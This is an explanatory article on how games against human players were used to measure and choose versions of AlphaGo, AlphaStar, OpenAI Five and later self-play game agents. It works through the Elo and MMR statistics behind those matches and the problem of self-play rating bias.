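# Matches against human professionals as a test and a guide for self-play game agents

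## The three systems, their matches and the question

AlphaGo, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are computer programs that learned to play Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2 at or near the level of the best human players. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google owns, built AlphaGo and AlphaStar. OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory, first built a simpler Dota 2 bot for one-on-one play and then OpenAI Five. All of them became strong largely by playing copies of themselves. OpenAI (2018) reported that OpenAI Five played 180 years' worth of games against itself every day. The programs' reputation rests on the far fewer games they played against people between 2015 and 2019. Developers used those games to measure the programs and sometimes to decide what to change. How much human opponents shaped the programs remains an open question.

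### Three games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Both players can see the whole board. Go is hard for computers because it has too many lines of play to search them all. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. AlphaGo narrows the search with neural networks that propose promising moves and estimate who is winning.

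Blizzard's StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy an opponent whose actions are hidden until a unit scouts them. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports that a player has roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at every step. StarCraft is also non-transitive, meaning that strategy A can beat B, and B can beat C, while C beats A. A ranking from weak to strong can't fully capture these relationships, which makes it harder to define "generally stronger".

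In Dota 2, a game by Valve, two teams of five play against each other. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and collects gold and experience to make it stronger. The team that destroys the other side's main building wins, usually after about 45 minutes. Here too, each side sees only the ground near its own units and buildings. OpenAI Five ran five copies of a single network, one for each hero. It played with 17 of the game's 117 heroes (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

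### Self-play, checkpoints and ratings

Self-play is training in which an agent learns from games against current or earlier copies of itself. In its simplest form, used in the early AlphaGo, the network plays a game to the end and receives +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The learning algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to make the moves it played more likely if it won and less likely if it lost. Because the opponent is a copy of the learner, it improves at the same pace over many repetitions.

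An agent that practises only against its present self can learn tricks that work on no other opponent, so all the teams added other opponents. AlphaGo's network played each game against a randomly chosen earlier version of itself. OpenAI Five played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. For AlphaStar, DeepMind built a league, a training population in which some agents are trained to find the weaknesses of others. Vinyals and colleagues used a league because plain self-play in a non-transitive game may cycle, with the agent relearning how to beat recent strategies while forgetting how to beat older ones.

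The AlphaGo versions that faced people and all the AlphaStar agents began by imitating recorded human games, while OpenAI's programs began from random parameters.

A checkpoint is a saved version of an agent's parameters at one point in training. The names AlphaGo and OpenAI Five each cover a long series of checkpoints. During OpenAI Five's training run, from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, the system published new parameters every 32 learning steps, and the team changed the network or the game environment more than twenty times. A match result therefore applies to one checkpoint, and one saved shortly before or after may play differently. In August 2017 SumaiL, then among the best one-against-one Dota players in the world, lost 6–0 to that day's version of OpenAI's bot. He then played the previous day's version. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that he "goes 2–1", which probably means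 he won two games and lost one.

Developers used ratings to compare checkpoints. Elo (for Go), MMR (on the StarCraft and Dota ladders) and TrueSkill (inside OpenAI) are scales on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about three games in four. An agent can earn a rating by playing older agents whose ratings the developers already know, so all three projects could measure progress without human opponents.

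### The matches

The table below lists the main tests against people, with the program's score first. For OpenAI Five, the last column gives the Dota 2 version that Berner and colleagues recorded for each game.

| Program | Date | Opponent | Score | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | October 2015 | Fan Hui, European champion | 5–0 | AlphaGo Fan |
| AlphaGo | March 2016 | Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles | 4–1 | AlphaGo Lee |
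| AlphaGo | December 2016 to January 2017 | Leading professionals, online | 60–0 | AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaGo | May 2017 | Ke Jie, world number one | 3–0 | AlphaGo Master |
| OpenAI 1v1 bot | 7 August 2017 | Blitz; Pajkatt; CC&C | 3–0; 2–1; 3–0 | Bot of 7 August |
| OpenAI 1v1 bot | 9 August 2017 | Arteezy | 10–0 | Bot of 9 August, with the 7 August bot playing the opening |
| OpenAI 1v1 bot | 10 August 2017 | SumaiL | 6–0 | Bot of 10 August |
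| OpenAI 1v1 bot | 10 August 2017 | SumaiL | 1–2 | Bot of 9 August |
| OpenAI 1v1 bot | 11 August 2017 | Dendi, former world champion | 2–0 | Bot of 11 August |
| OpenAI Five | 6 June 2018 | OpenAI staff team; audience team | 2–0; 2–0 | 7.13 |
| OpenAI Five | 5 August 2018 | Team of match commentators | 2–1 | 7.16 |
| OpenAI Five | 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | 7.16 |
| OpenAI Five | 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming; Chinese Legends | 0–1; 0–1 | 7.19 |
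| OpenAI Five | 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | 7.19 |
| OpenAI Five | 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | 7.19 and 7.20 |
| OpenAI Five | 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | 7.20d |
| OpenAI Five | 13 April 2019 | OG, world champions | 2–0 | 7.21d |
| OpenAI Five | 18–21 April 2019 | 3,193 teams from the public | 7,215–42 | April 2019 |
| AlphaStar | December 2018 | TLO | 5–0 | League agents |
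| AlphaStar | 19 December 2018 | MaNa | 5–0 | League agents, a week of training later |
| AlphaStar | January 2019 | MaNa, exhibition game | 0–1 | Prototype that had to move the game camera |
| AlphaStar | 2019 | StarCraft II ladder, 30 games per race | 3,699 MMR on average | AlphaStar Supervised (imitation only) |
| AlphaStar | 2019 | StarCraft II ladder, 60 games per race | Top 0.5% of players | AlphaStar Mid (27 days in the league) |
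| AlphaStar | 2019 | StarCraft II ladder, 30 further games per race | 6,275 MMR (Protoss), 6,048 (Terran), 5,835 (Zerg) | AlphaStar Final (44 days in the league) |

DeepMind's publications support the AlphaGo rows. Silver, Huang and colleagues report the five games against Fan Hui. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, gives the names of the versions and reports the win over Lee Sedol and the 60 online games. That paper is about AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without any human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, identify Master as the version that beat Ke Jie. The scores of 4–1 against Lee and 3–0 against Ke are from the public matches.

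Master played online under an account name, and DeepMind disclosed in January 2017 that the player was AlphaGo. Ke Jie had already lost to it by then. Fortune (2017) relayed an account from another player, Ali Jabarin, who ran into Ke afterwards and found him "a bit shocked" and repeating "it's too strong".

Some of these scores overstate how well the programs did. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), the announcement of 11 August, described the company's bot as undefeated that week against many top professionals, including SumaiL. This is true of whole matches against the newest bot, but Pajkatt had won a single game, and SumaiL may have won two against the bot of 9 August. In the public games of April 2019, OpenAI counted every game that the humans abandoned as a win for the program, and these made up 3,140 of its 7,215 wins. The program still won about 99% of the games that people played to the end.

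The opponents were not always at their best either. TLO is a Zerg professional but used Protoss against AlphaStar, because it was the only race the agents could play at the time. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) still puts him at Grandmaster level, the top tier of the ladder, with Protoss. The ladder games of 2019 were closer to ordinary competition. Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, chose the opponents and maps, and AlphaStar played all three races from an anonymous account. Vinyals and colleagues point out that these games could not measure whether a person who played the same agent repeatedly would find a way to exploit it.

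The programs in the table did better after losing to people, but more self-play and better engineering could explain this just as well as anything the developers learned from the defeats. OpenAI Five lost five of the 24 games that Berner and colleagues list against high-skill players. All five losses were in August 2018, and it won the next twelve games, but it had also kept training against itself through that autumn. AlphaGo lost one game to Lee Sedol in 2016, and the later Master version won all 63 of its games in the table. Master used a newer algorithm and network design than the version that played Lee. When Silver and colleagues tested the parts of that design in the AlphaGo Zero paper, each of the two main changes to the network added around 600 Elo points.

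### Three uses of one lost game

Pajkatt's win shows that a developer can use a result in different ways. On the evening of 7 August 2017, he bought a magic wand, an item that restores health, early in the game. He baited the bot into a fight, recovered with the wand and other healing items, and won. OpenAI's bots chose from a fixed list of a few dozen item builds, none of which included an early wand. OpenAI said the bot was generally very good at predicting who would win a fight, but it had never faced an opponent with a wand that early.

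An evaluation signal is a result used to estimate how strong an agent is. Pajkatt's game became one when OpenAI recorded the score as 2–1 instead of 3–0. Recording the score gave OpenAI a slightly better idea of where its bot stood among professionals, but it did not change the bot.

A selection signal is a result used to choose between versions, settings or designs. OpenAI also used the loss this way when it added Pajkatt's item build to the list. After that, copies of the bot could have an early wand in self-play. If the team had instead gone back to an older checkpoint because of the defeat, that would also have been selection.

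A training signal is a result or record that directly changes the agent's parameters during learning. Pajkatt's game would have been one if OpenAI had fed the recording, or at least its outcome, into the learning algorithm, which would have made the bot's losing moves less likely. OpenAI does not describe doing this. The parameters did change after the loss, but through games between copies of the bot, under a setting that people had chosen because of Pajkatt's game.

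A defeat can therefore change even a program that never trains on human games. It acts as a selection signal, which affects the program only after the developers decide what went wrong and then what to do about it, whereas a training signal changes the parameters without any further decision.

### Whom the programs learned to beat

At OpenAI, Berner and colleagues sought a policy (the rule by which an agent picks its actions) that maximises the probability of winning "against professional human experts". Yet the opponents in OpenAI Five's training games were not those professionals, and in June 2018 OpenAI said that the system learned with "no human data" and did not "bootstrap from human replays". Berner and colleagues later noted a small exception to this. To vary the items that heroes bought during training, the system sometimes inserted others, in proportion to how often people buy them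 for that hero.

Human play can enter a system by three routes. The first is training data, from which OpenAI excluded almost all human play. The second is the developers' own knowledge of the game. Berner and colleagues used team members' familiarity with Dota to build the reward function, the list of events for which the agent earns or loses points. The third is test results, which here are the results of the matches in the table.

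It is also possible that no connection was necessary, because an agent that gets good enough against itself will beat professionals along with everybody else. Game theory partly supports this. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each sign at random with equal probability cannot lose on average to anyone. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, certain forms of self-play approach a safe strategy like this, called an equilibrium. But it is not the strategy that wins most often against a particular opponent. Suppose a person throws rock half the time and splits the rest evenly between paper and scissors. Always throwing paper then wins half the rounds and loses only a quarter, but it loses every round to anyone who notices and switches to scissors. Taken literally, OpenAI's goal calls for whatever strategy beats professionals most often, even if it resembles always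 throwing paper, whereas self-play, when it works as hoped, leads towards the safe strategy.

Neither laboratory could assume that skill from self-play would carry over to matches against people. In March 2017, OpenAI's first one-against-one agent defeated other bots "but got confused against humans". Vinyals and colleagues list the risk that strategies discovered in self-play may not be effective against human players as one of the difficulties of StarCraft. Both teams therefore had a reason to test their agents against people and to act on the results.

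A team can test its agent against people without adapting it to them, by entering it on the ladder, recording its rating and leaving it unchanged. It can also adapt the agent in a way that raises its general strength. Pajkatt's wand is probably a case of this, because any opponent, human or not, can buy the item and heal in the middle of a fight, and a bot that copes with it is better against all of them. Or a team can adapt the agent to human habits alone. Berner and colleagues observed that people often turn cautious when their hero is low on health. An agent tuned to exploit that caution would do better against people but not against a copy of itself that keeps fighting at low health.

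The question is whether results against people pushed AlphaGo, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five towards beating human styles of play in particular, or only measured general strength gained in other ways. An agent specialised in human styles would do better against people than its results against equally strong non-human opponents would predict. The table includes only human opponents, so it isn't enough to make that comparison.

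## How games against people become a strength estimate

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1, and OpenAI Five beat OG 2–0. To get from a score like that to a statement about strength, an analyst needs a model that connects strength with the chance of winning. The usual one is the Elo formula. If d is A's rating minus B's rating, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%, or odds of ten to one. Solving for d turns a win rate p back into a lead: d = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)). Only differences matter. Adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would leave every prediction the same, so an Elo scale has no natural zero and somebody has to pick one. (The AlphaGo Zero paper prints the formula with e in place of 10, which would make a 200-point lead worth only 62%. Silver and colleagues give 75% for 200 points elsewhere in the same paper, so their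 ratings evidently follow the usual form.)

After every game, an Elo ladder compares the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) with the probability of winning that the formula predicted. It then moves the player's rating by K times the difference, where K is a constant the site chooses. With K = 10, a win over an equal opponent adds 5 points. A larger K makes the rating follow recent form more closely but also fluctuate more.

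### What a short match can show

Suppose the program wins each game against a given opponent with the same unknown probability p, independently of the other games. Suppose also that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior). Four wins have probability p⁴ and one loss has probability 1 − p, so after a 4–1 result the probability density of p is proportional to p⁴(1 − p). Multiplying by 30 makes the total 1. The middle 95% of this distribution runs from about 0.36 to 0.96, which corresponds to an Elo difference of about −100 to +540 points.

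AlphaGo's win over Lee thus fits a program slightly weaker than he was, and it also fits one that would lose to him about once in 23 games. The same calculation for four of the matches gives:

| Match | Score | 95% interval for the win probability | Elo lead | Probability that the program was the stronger side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five against OG | 2–0 | 0.29 to 0.99 | −150 to +830 | 88% |
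| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol | 4–1 | 0.36 to 0.96 | −100 to +540 | 89% |
| AlphaGo against Ke Jie | 3–0 | 0.40 to 0.99 | −70 to +880 | 94% |
| AlphaGo against Fan Hui | 5–0 | 0.54 to 0.996 | +30 to +950 | 98% |

Only the Fan Hui match rules out equal strength at this level of confidence. The 2–0 win over OG and the 4–1 win over Lee are about equally good evidence that the winning program was stronger, although the Lee match was longer.

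With so few games, the starting assumption also affects the estimate. With a uniform prior, the average estimate of p after a 4–1 result is 0.71. Someone who had expected a close contest, as if they had already seen four wins and four losses, would estimate 0.60.

Playing more games narrows the estimate slowly. For a player who scores about 75%, it takes roughly 250 games to estimate the Elo lead to within 50 points either way. AlphaGo Master's 60–0 online record puts the lower end of the interval for its expected score at 0.94, or a lead of about 480 Elo, but a perfect record provides almost no information about the upper end. Master also played many professionals of different strengths, so the figure describes an average over them.

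Games in a match are not fully independent, partly because people learn from one game to the next. If a player finds a trick in the third game that works every time, p drops from then on. A match that ends after two games can't show this, so we don't know whether OG would have found such a trick with more games. A player's condition can also affect several results at once, since a professional who is nervous or jet-lagged for a week plays all five games in that state. Statisticians often account for such shared influences by counting "effective" games. If the results of any two games have a correlation of 0.2, five games carry about as much information as 2.8 independent ones, and every interval in the table should be wider.

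Much of this favours the program. In most of these matches, the human began with little experience of playing the program, and the match ended before he could gain much.

The quantity p also applies only to one pairing, a particular version of AlphaGo against Lee Sedol in March 2016. Extending it to "professionals" requires the further assumption behind every Elo scale, that one number per player can predict all results. This assumption holds only approximately in a non-transitive game.

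### Anchoring self-play ratings

When programs play one another instead of people, a laboratory can run thousands of games, so luck matters little and bias becomes the main problem.

A hypothetical example shows how the bias can arise. Each new version of a program is 200 Elo points stronger than the last in games against other opponents, a lead that predicts about three wins in four. But it beats its immediate predecessor in ten games out of eleven, a 400-point lead, because it learned in training to exploit that version's particular mistakes. After five such steps, ratings based on games between successive versions have risen by 2,000 points, while the program has gained only 1,000 against everybody else. More games between the versions would make the inflated figure more precise but would not correct it.

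David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, said in a question session on Reddit that each major version up to Master had beaten its predecessor even after giving it three handicap stones, which are extra stones placed on the board before play starts. He cautioned that the networks had no special training for handicap games and that AlphaGo, because it learned by self-play, was "specially good at defeating weaker versions of itself". Pookpooi copied his answer to a Go forum in *AlphaGo second paper released*.

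Similarly, OpenAI (2019) reported that the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG won 99.9% of its games against the version that had lost to professionals the previous August. That win rate corresponds to an Elo lead of about 1,200 points. OpenAI warned that the comparison favoured the newer version, because both played on the current release of Dota 2 and the older one had trained on an earlier release. OpenAI Five played far too few games against professional teams to confirm a gap of that size.

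In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues write that without results against people, AlphaGo's ratings are "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". To build their scale, they ran a tournament at five seconds per move between AlphaGo Zero, Master, the versions that had beaten Lee Sedol and Fan Hui, and a version of Zero that used its neural network without search. They fixed the ratings of the Fan Hui version and three older Go programs (Crazy Stone, Pachi and GnuGo) at values from their earlier paper. They then added the results of AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol and used a program called BayesElo to estimate the other ratings.

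The resulting ratings were 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, 4,858 for Master, 3,739 for the version that played Lee and 3,144 for the version that played Fan Hui. Zero's 327-point lead over Master predicts that it would win 87% of their games. This agrees well with a separate match with two hours of thinking time per side, in which Zero won 89 out of 100 games.

Much less evidence connects the scale to people. It comes from two matches against two men, ten games in total, with official scores of 5–0 and 4–1. The interval for the 4–1 result alone is about 640 points wide. These matches tie the two older versions to human ratings, but the 1,119-point gap between Master and the version that beat Lee comes from games among programs. If self-play bias accounts for part of that gap, the two matches can't correct it. Master's 60 online wins show that it was far stronger than its human opponents, but its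 results would have been much the same if its true lead were several hundred points smaller than the scale implies.

Vinyals and colleagues kept AlphaStar's internal Elo ratings separate from its ratings against people. They set the internal scale's zero at Elite, the strongest built-in computer opponent they used. That scale showed progress during training but not how the agents compared with human players, so they also had the agents play on the ladder.

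### AlphaStar's test on Battle.net

The test took place on Battle.net's European server, where about 90,000 people had played enough in recent months to receive a rank. Blizzard asked players whether they would take part, and most agreed. AlphaStar played only against those who agreed. They could not see when they were facing it, because it used anonymous account names, as many people on the ladder do. AlphaStar did not receive its opponent's identity either. It played under speed and camera limits that a professional player had approved. Blizzard had changed the set of ladder maps a few weeks earlier. Instead of retraining AlphaStar, DeepMind used only the four of the seven current maps that it had already trained on.

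Anonymity matters for the rating because players who recognise the agent may look up its earlier games or try odd openings they would never risk against a person. AlphaStar's rating would then be based on games against prepared opponents, while the people it is ranked against earned theirs in ordinary games.

AlphaStar Supervised, the imitation-only checkpoint, started on a new account for each race. Battle.net's usual MMR updates placed it at 3,947 with Terran, 3,607 with Protoss and 3,544 with Zerg. AlphaStar Mid also started on new accounts and played 60 games per race. After 50 games the accounts were no longer anonymous, and DeepMind stopped the run while the rating was still rising. AlphaStar Mid's rating is therefore probably too low, which would exaggerate the gain from it to the final version.

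For AlphaStar Final, DeepMind spread the 30 games per race over several accounts, partly to save time and partly to avoid being recognised again. It started them at ratings drawn at random from its estimates for the midpoint agents. Thirty games are not many for a ladder rating to move away from an arbitrary starting point, so Vinyals and colleagues calculated the rating themselves with the model that Blizzard uses:

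P(win) ≈ Φ((r − rᵢ) / 568)

Here r is the agent's rating, rᵢ is the rating of its i-th opponent, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the ratings are equal. The estimate is the r that makes the observed wins and losses most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. If an agent beat players rated 6,000 and 6,200 and lost to one rated 6,400, its estimated rating would be about 6,470. Multiplying the probabilities of separate games assumes, again, that the games are independent.

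This calculation gave the agent final ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, all at Grandmaster level. Vinyals and colleagues place the agent above 99.8% of ranked players, so roughly 180 people on the server ranked above it.

An MMR point is worth about half an Elo point. Under Blizzard's formula, a lead of 200 MMR corresponds to winning 64% of games, compared with 76% for a lead of 200 Elo. Thirty games against evenly matched opponents give a rating estimate with a margin of error of about 250 MMR either way at 95% confidence, and lopsided pairings make the margin wider. The 440-point gap between Protoss and Zerg is probably real, but the gaps between races with adjacent ratings could be luck.

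To check the calculation, the team applied it to the latest 200 games of TLO, who by then was advising the project. The formula gave 6,334, and Battle.net's own average for him was 6,336. Both numbers presumably rest on much the same games, so the check confirms that the formula reproduces the ladder's arithmetic, but not that 200 games can measure a player's strength to within two points. A second check showed that AlphaStar's win rate fell as its opponents got better, at about the rate the MMR model predicts, as did the win rates of human players above 6,000 MMR. An agent that easily beat ordinary players but did unusually badly against the best would not have fit the model's predictions.

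TLO's rating of 6,336 was slightly above that of AlphaStar's best race. Taken at face value, the formula predicts that he would win about 54% of games against the Protoss agent and 81% against the Zerg agent. The ladder result is good evidence that AlphaStar had reached the level where professionals play, but it provides no evidence that the agent would beat most of them in a match.

A match would also let an opponent study AlphaStar over repeated games. Players on Battle.net did not know they were facing it and mostly had no chance to study it, so its resistance to repeated play remained untested. MaNa, who had beaten the January prototype, told DeepMind that "as a pro, I can still spot some of the system's weaknesses", but he had no opportunity to exploit them on the ladder.

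### OpenAI Five Arena

OpenAI chose almost the opposite design. It announced the opponent in advance, let anyone register, and posted every result on a public leaderboard. From 18 to 21 April 2019, people could play against OpenAI Five or alongside it in the Arena. OpenAI already knew that clever strategies could beat its one-against-one bot, and it used the Arena to find out how far the same was true of OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues point out that a single match against the world champions shows great skill but not that the program can deal with everything the public might try.

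The program won 7,215 of its 7,257 competitive games (99.4%), but that figure includes 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, some right after choosing heroes and before play had begun. Most of these were probably real wins, since people tend to leave when they are losing, but a few players may have left for technical or personal reasons. Without the abandoned games, the program won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%.

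That correction is biased in the other direction, because it removes many games that the program was winning and none that it lost. The true win rate, if everyone had played every game to the end, lies somewhere between the two figures. They differ by only a small percentage, but they correspond to Elo leads of about 890 and 790 points.

Neither number is a rating against professionals. A win rate measures strength relative to the opponents faced, so converting it to a rating requires knowing how good they were. On Battle.net, every opponent had an MMR, which the formula used. The Arena totals cover 3,193 teams that signed up, whatever their level. If one game in a hundred had been against a professional team, OpenAI Five could have lost 42 of those roughly 73 games, more than half, and still finished with the same record.

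The evidence is better but incomplete on the question that OpenAI meant to ask. Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 human wins, so at least some of them won more than once. A reliable exploit would have produced a long run of wins by one team, but the totals don't show whether any team had such a run. The average team played only 2.3 games, and the Arena was open for only four days. Most people who tried something unusual had little time to refine it, and a good trick had little time to spread to other teams.

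### Tests of newer agents

Three agents from 2025 and 2026 show how developers have since handled these problems. One played many games against a single expert, and the other two played on public ladders for weeks or months.

The first is Ataraxos, which plays Stratego, a board game in which each side arranges pieces whose ranks the opponent cannot see. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), by Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, reports 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, whom another veteran player calls the best Stratego player ever. Ataraxos won 15, lost one and drew four.

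The team played so many games for two reasons. Good Stratego requires a lot of randomness, so a competent player beats a top player more often than in chess, and a short match would have shown little about who was stronger. A long match also gave Niemeijer time to look for weaknesses in Ataraxos. The team told him beforehand that the program would not adapt to him, so anything that worked once could work again. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program.

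If each side had been equally likely to win a decisive game, Ataraxos would have had a 17 in 65,536 chance of winning at least 15 of 16, or about 0.00026, which is the p-value in the paper. With a uniform prior, the interval for its chance of winning a decisive game runs from 0.71 to 0.99. This result comfortably rules out an even contest, unlike the 4–1 over Lee. It also partly addresses the independence problem, because a repeatable exploit could have appeared in any of the 20 games. However, like AlphaGo's matches, it covers only one opponent.

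Generals.io let developers test an agent both on a ladder and in long series against the best players. In this online strategy game, two armies expand across a grid and try to capture each other's base, and each side sees only the squares next to its own. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for seven days on four graphics processors. It started from random parameters, used no human games, played only against its current self, and was rewarded only for winning. They then ran one checkpoint, unchanged, on the public ladder for two months.

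The agent won 946 of its 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. As expected, its win rate fell as its human opponents' ratings rose, from 88% against players rated below 80, to 84% and 80% in the next two bands, and 70% against those rated 100 or more. It finished first in all ten weekly standings. Straka and colleagues say the standings are one continuous record and "not ten independent tests", since a player who leads one week starts the next week ahead.

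They also checked whether the agent's first place depended on how the site calculates ratings. They collected all 173,776 ranked games from the two months, played by 14,616 players, and recomputed every player's rating from the same starting value under six settings. The agent came first under all six. With K = 10, where a rating reflects about the last 40 games, it led by 154 Elo points, and the chance that some other player was really as good was 0.3%. With K = 40, where a rating reflects about the last ten games, the lead was almost the same, but that chance rose to 25% because among thousands of players someone is always on a lucky streak.

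The agent won 189 games and lost 67 against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time. The 95% interval for its win probability is about 0.68 to 0.79, which corresponds to a lead of about 130 to 230 Elo points. Against shimatetsu, the other top player, it won 32 games and lost 18, a win rate of 64%. The lower end of that 95% interval is only about 0.50, so 50 games are barely enough to show that the agent is stronger.

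Mithraaaa played the same frozen checkpoint 256 times and still lost about three games in four. AlphaStar's ladder test did not include repeated play of this length. A rise in his win rate from the early games to the late ones would be a better sign of an exploit than the total, but a reliable exploit would have been hard to miss in a series that long. The agent's identity was less strictly hidden than in DeepMind's test. One of its two accounts was called "Average Joe", but the other had a name that looks like a training run label, so anyone who played against it could guess it was an AI.

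Win rates from the three games cannot be compared directly, because chance plays a larger part in some games than in others and the agents faced different sets of opponents. OpenAI Five won 99% of its games against all comers, while the Generals.io agent lost 12% of its games even against people rated below 80. In a game with hidden bases and random maps, a 74% win rate against the strongest human may represent as much superiority as a much higher win rate would in Go.

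A percentile depends on which players are counted, and AlphaStar's 99.8% is a percentile among ranked players. The same problem arises in *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025), which tested agents trained on recorded battles supplemented with self-play games. On Pokémon Showdown, an online battle site, 5,095 usernames had played one of the tested formats, but only 2,661 had played enough to have a valid score. Many people also use several usernames, so counting usernames does not give a percentile among people.

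The last of the three agents also plays Pokémon, and it had the least favorable results. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) describes an agent for VGC, the format of the official championships. Two versions of the agent, native and scaled, each played 75 best-of-three sets on Showdown's ladder from a new account. The native version won 44 sets and the scaled version won 45. Their combined win rate was 59% (89 of 150 sets), with a 95% interval of 51% to 67%, against opponents with an average rating of about 1,320.

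The native version's rating climbed from 1,000 to a peak of 1,492, and it briefly entered the top 500. It dropped out within ten sets, and over both runs the accounts' ratings kept returning to between 1,350 and 1,400. *PokaiTrainer* reports that range, rather than the peak, as the agent's strength. A rating that changes with every result will at some point rise well above the player's level by luck, and a longer run is likely to have a higher peak.

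In internal tests, the scaled version had won 59.6% against the native one. On the ladder, its advantage in individual games was 2.9 percentage points, and its estimated win rate against a random opponent was slightly lower than the native version's, at 71.9% compared with 73.7%. These ladder results are too imprecise to show whether the internal gain carried over to people. The two runs contain only 354 games in total, and the 95% margin on a difference in win rate is about ten points either way, which is consistent with no advantage or with one as large as the internal tests had suggested.

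## How developers chose which version to play

By early April 2019, OpenAI Five's training run had published more than 220,000 versions of its parameters, and strong human teams had played 18 games against them. Professionals could not have tested so many versions. For everyday choices between checkpoints, settings and designs, OpenAI and DeepMind had programs play one another and kept the winners. The two developers used different procedures and required versions to beat different opponents.

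### OpenAI Five's reference pool

OpenAI rated new versions with TrueSkill, which stores an estimate of each player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. Berner and colleagues set zero on their scale to the skill of an agent that plays at random. Their simple hand-written bot, which could beat beginners but not amateurs, scored about 105, and the version that beat OG scored 254. A difference of about 8.3 points corresponds to an 80% win rate.

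The ratings depended on a reference pool, a fixed set of earlier agents or bots against which new versions are rated automatically. The team first had the reference agents play many games against each other to establish their ratings. During training, a separate group of computers then repeated this cycle:

1. Download the latest version of the parameters and give it the previous version's rating as a starting point.
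2. Play it against reference agents that are close to it in skill, ideally within 10 points, where the weaker side still wins at least 15% of games.
3. After each game, update the new version's rating and leave the reference agent's rating alone.
4. After 750 games, record the result and move on to whatever version is now the latest.

A cycle took about two hours. OpenAI kept adding agents to the pool as OpenAI Five became too strong for the old ones, but Berner and colleagues used a single pool of 83 agents for all the results in their paper. Most of these were earlier versions of OpenAI Five, and some of the weaker ones came from smaller experiments.

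Luck has little effect on a rating based on 750 games. Against evenly matched opponents, that many games measure a win rate to within about 3.6 percentage points at 95% confidence, or slightly less than one TrueSkill point. With twelve cycles a day, the rating computers played about 9,000 games a day, more than the public played in the whole Arena. Chance in training added more noise. When the team trained four small agents with identical settings, their ratings typically varied by about 2 points.

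The team used these ratings to help decide which changes to keep. When it performed surgery, its method of changing the network or the game environment during training, the new agent was supposed to match the old one's TrueSkill. Some attempts failed, and the team undid them. Because of restarts and returns to earlier versions, 180 days of training took ten months. The team also compared settings by win rate. It continued training one skilled agent with several different time horizons (how far into the future the agent counts rewards) and had the resulting agents play the original. Horizons of 6 to 12 minutes did better than the previous 3 minutes.

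The rating scale favoured newer agents because older ones had not trained on the current release of Dota 2. OpenAI's comparison with the August 2018 version had the same bias. Berner and colleagues believe this contributed to a bend in the rating curve late in the run, around the time they let the agent pay to revive dead heroes and moved to version 7.20 of the game.

This inflation exaggerates progress over several months, but it matters little when a team is choosing an agent for next week's match. Human players also use the current release, so an agent trained on it has a real advantage over its predecessors. OpenAI moved to version 7.21d only eight days before the match against OG.

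The pool's narrow membership is a bigger problem. If the 83 agents were spread evenly along the scale, only about three would be within ten points of the top, and the best version's rating would depend on games against a few of its recent predecessors. Those games would not reveal a weakness that they all shared. Pajkatt's early wand exposed a weakness of this kind in the one-against-one bot that no number of games between its copies could have revealed.

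### A bot made from two versions

OpenAI chose the one-against-one bot in a more improvised way. The bot's TrueSkill curve came from games between bots, but the team also measured progress against human testers of increasing skill. According to OpenAI, the bot first beat a tester rated 1,500 MMR in early June 2017, was winning most of its games against one rated 3,000 by the end of the month, and barely got its first win against a semi-professional rated 7,500 on 8 July. The team also chose the bot's item build for evaluation from an approved list.

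On 9 August, three hours before Arteezy was due to play, the team tested its latest bot, and it lost a lot of health in the first wave, the opening clash between the two sides' computer-controlled soldiers. The team considered returning to an earlier version, but the bot played superbly after that. It had learned to bait other bots into attacking too aggressively by losing health early.

More self-play eventually solved the problem, because copies of the bot learned to counter the bait. In the meantime, the team combined two versions, so that Monday's bot controlled the first wave and the new bot took over afterwards. They finished with twenty minutes to spare, and the combined bot beat Arteezy 10–0.

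The bot had developed its baiting habit against other bots, and the habit could have raised its rating in games against them. The team noticed the habit by watching the bot play, and they needed to know Dota to judge that its opening was poor and the rest of its play excellent. They relied on that knowledge to choose which version Arteezy faced. Nobody knows whether he would have taken the bait, because the team removed the habit before he arrived.

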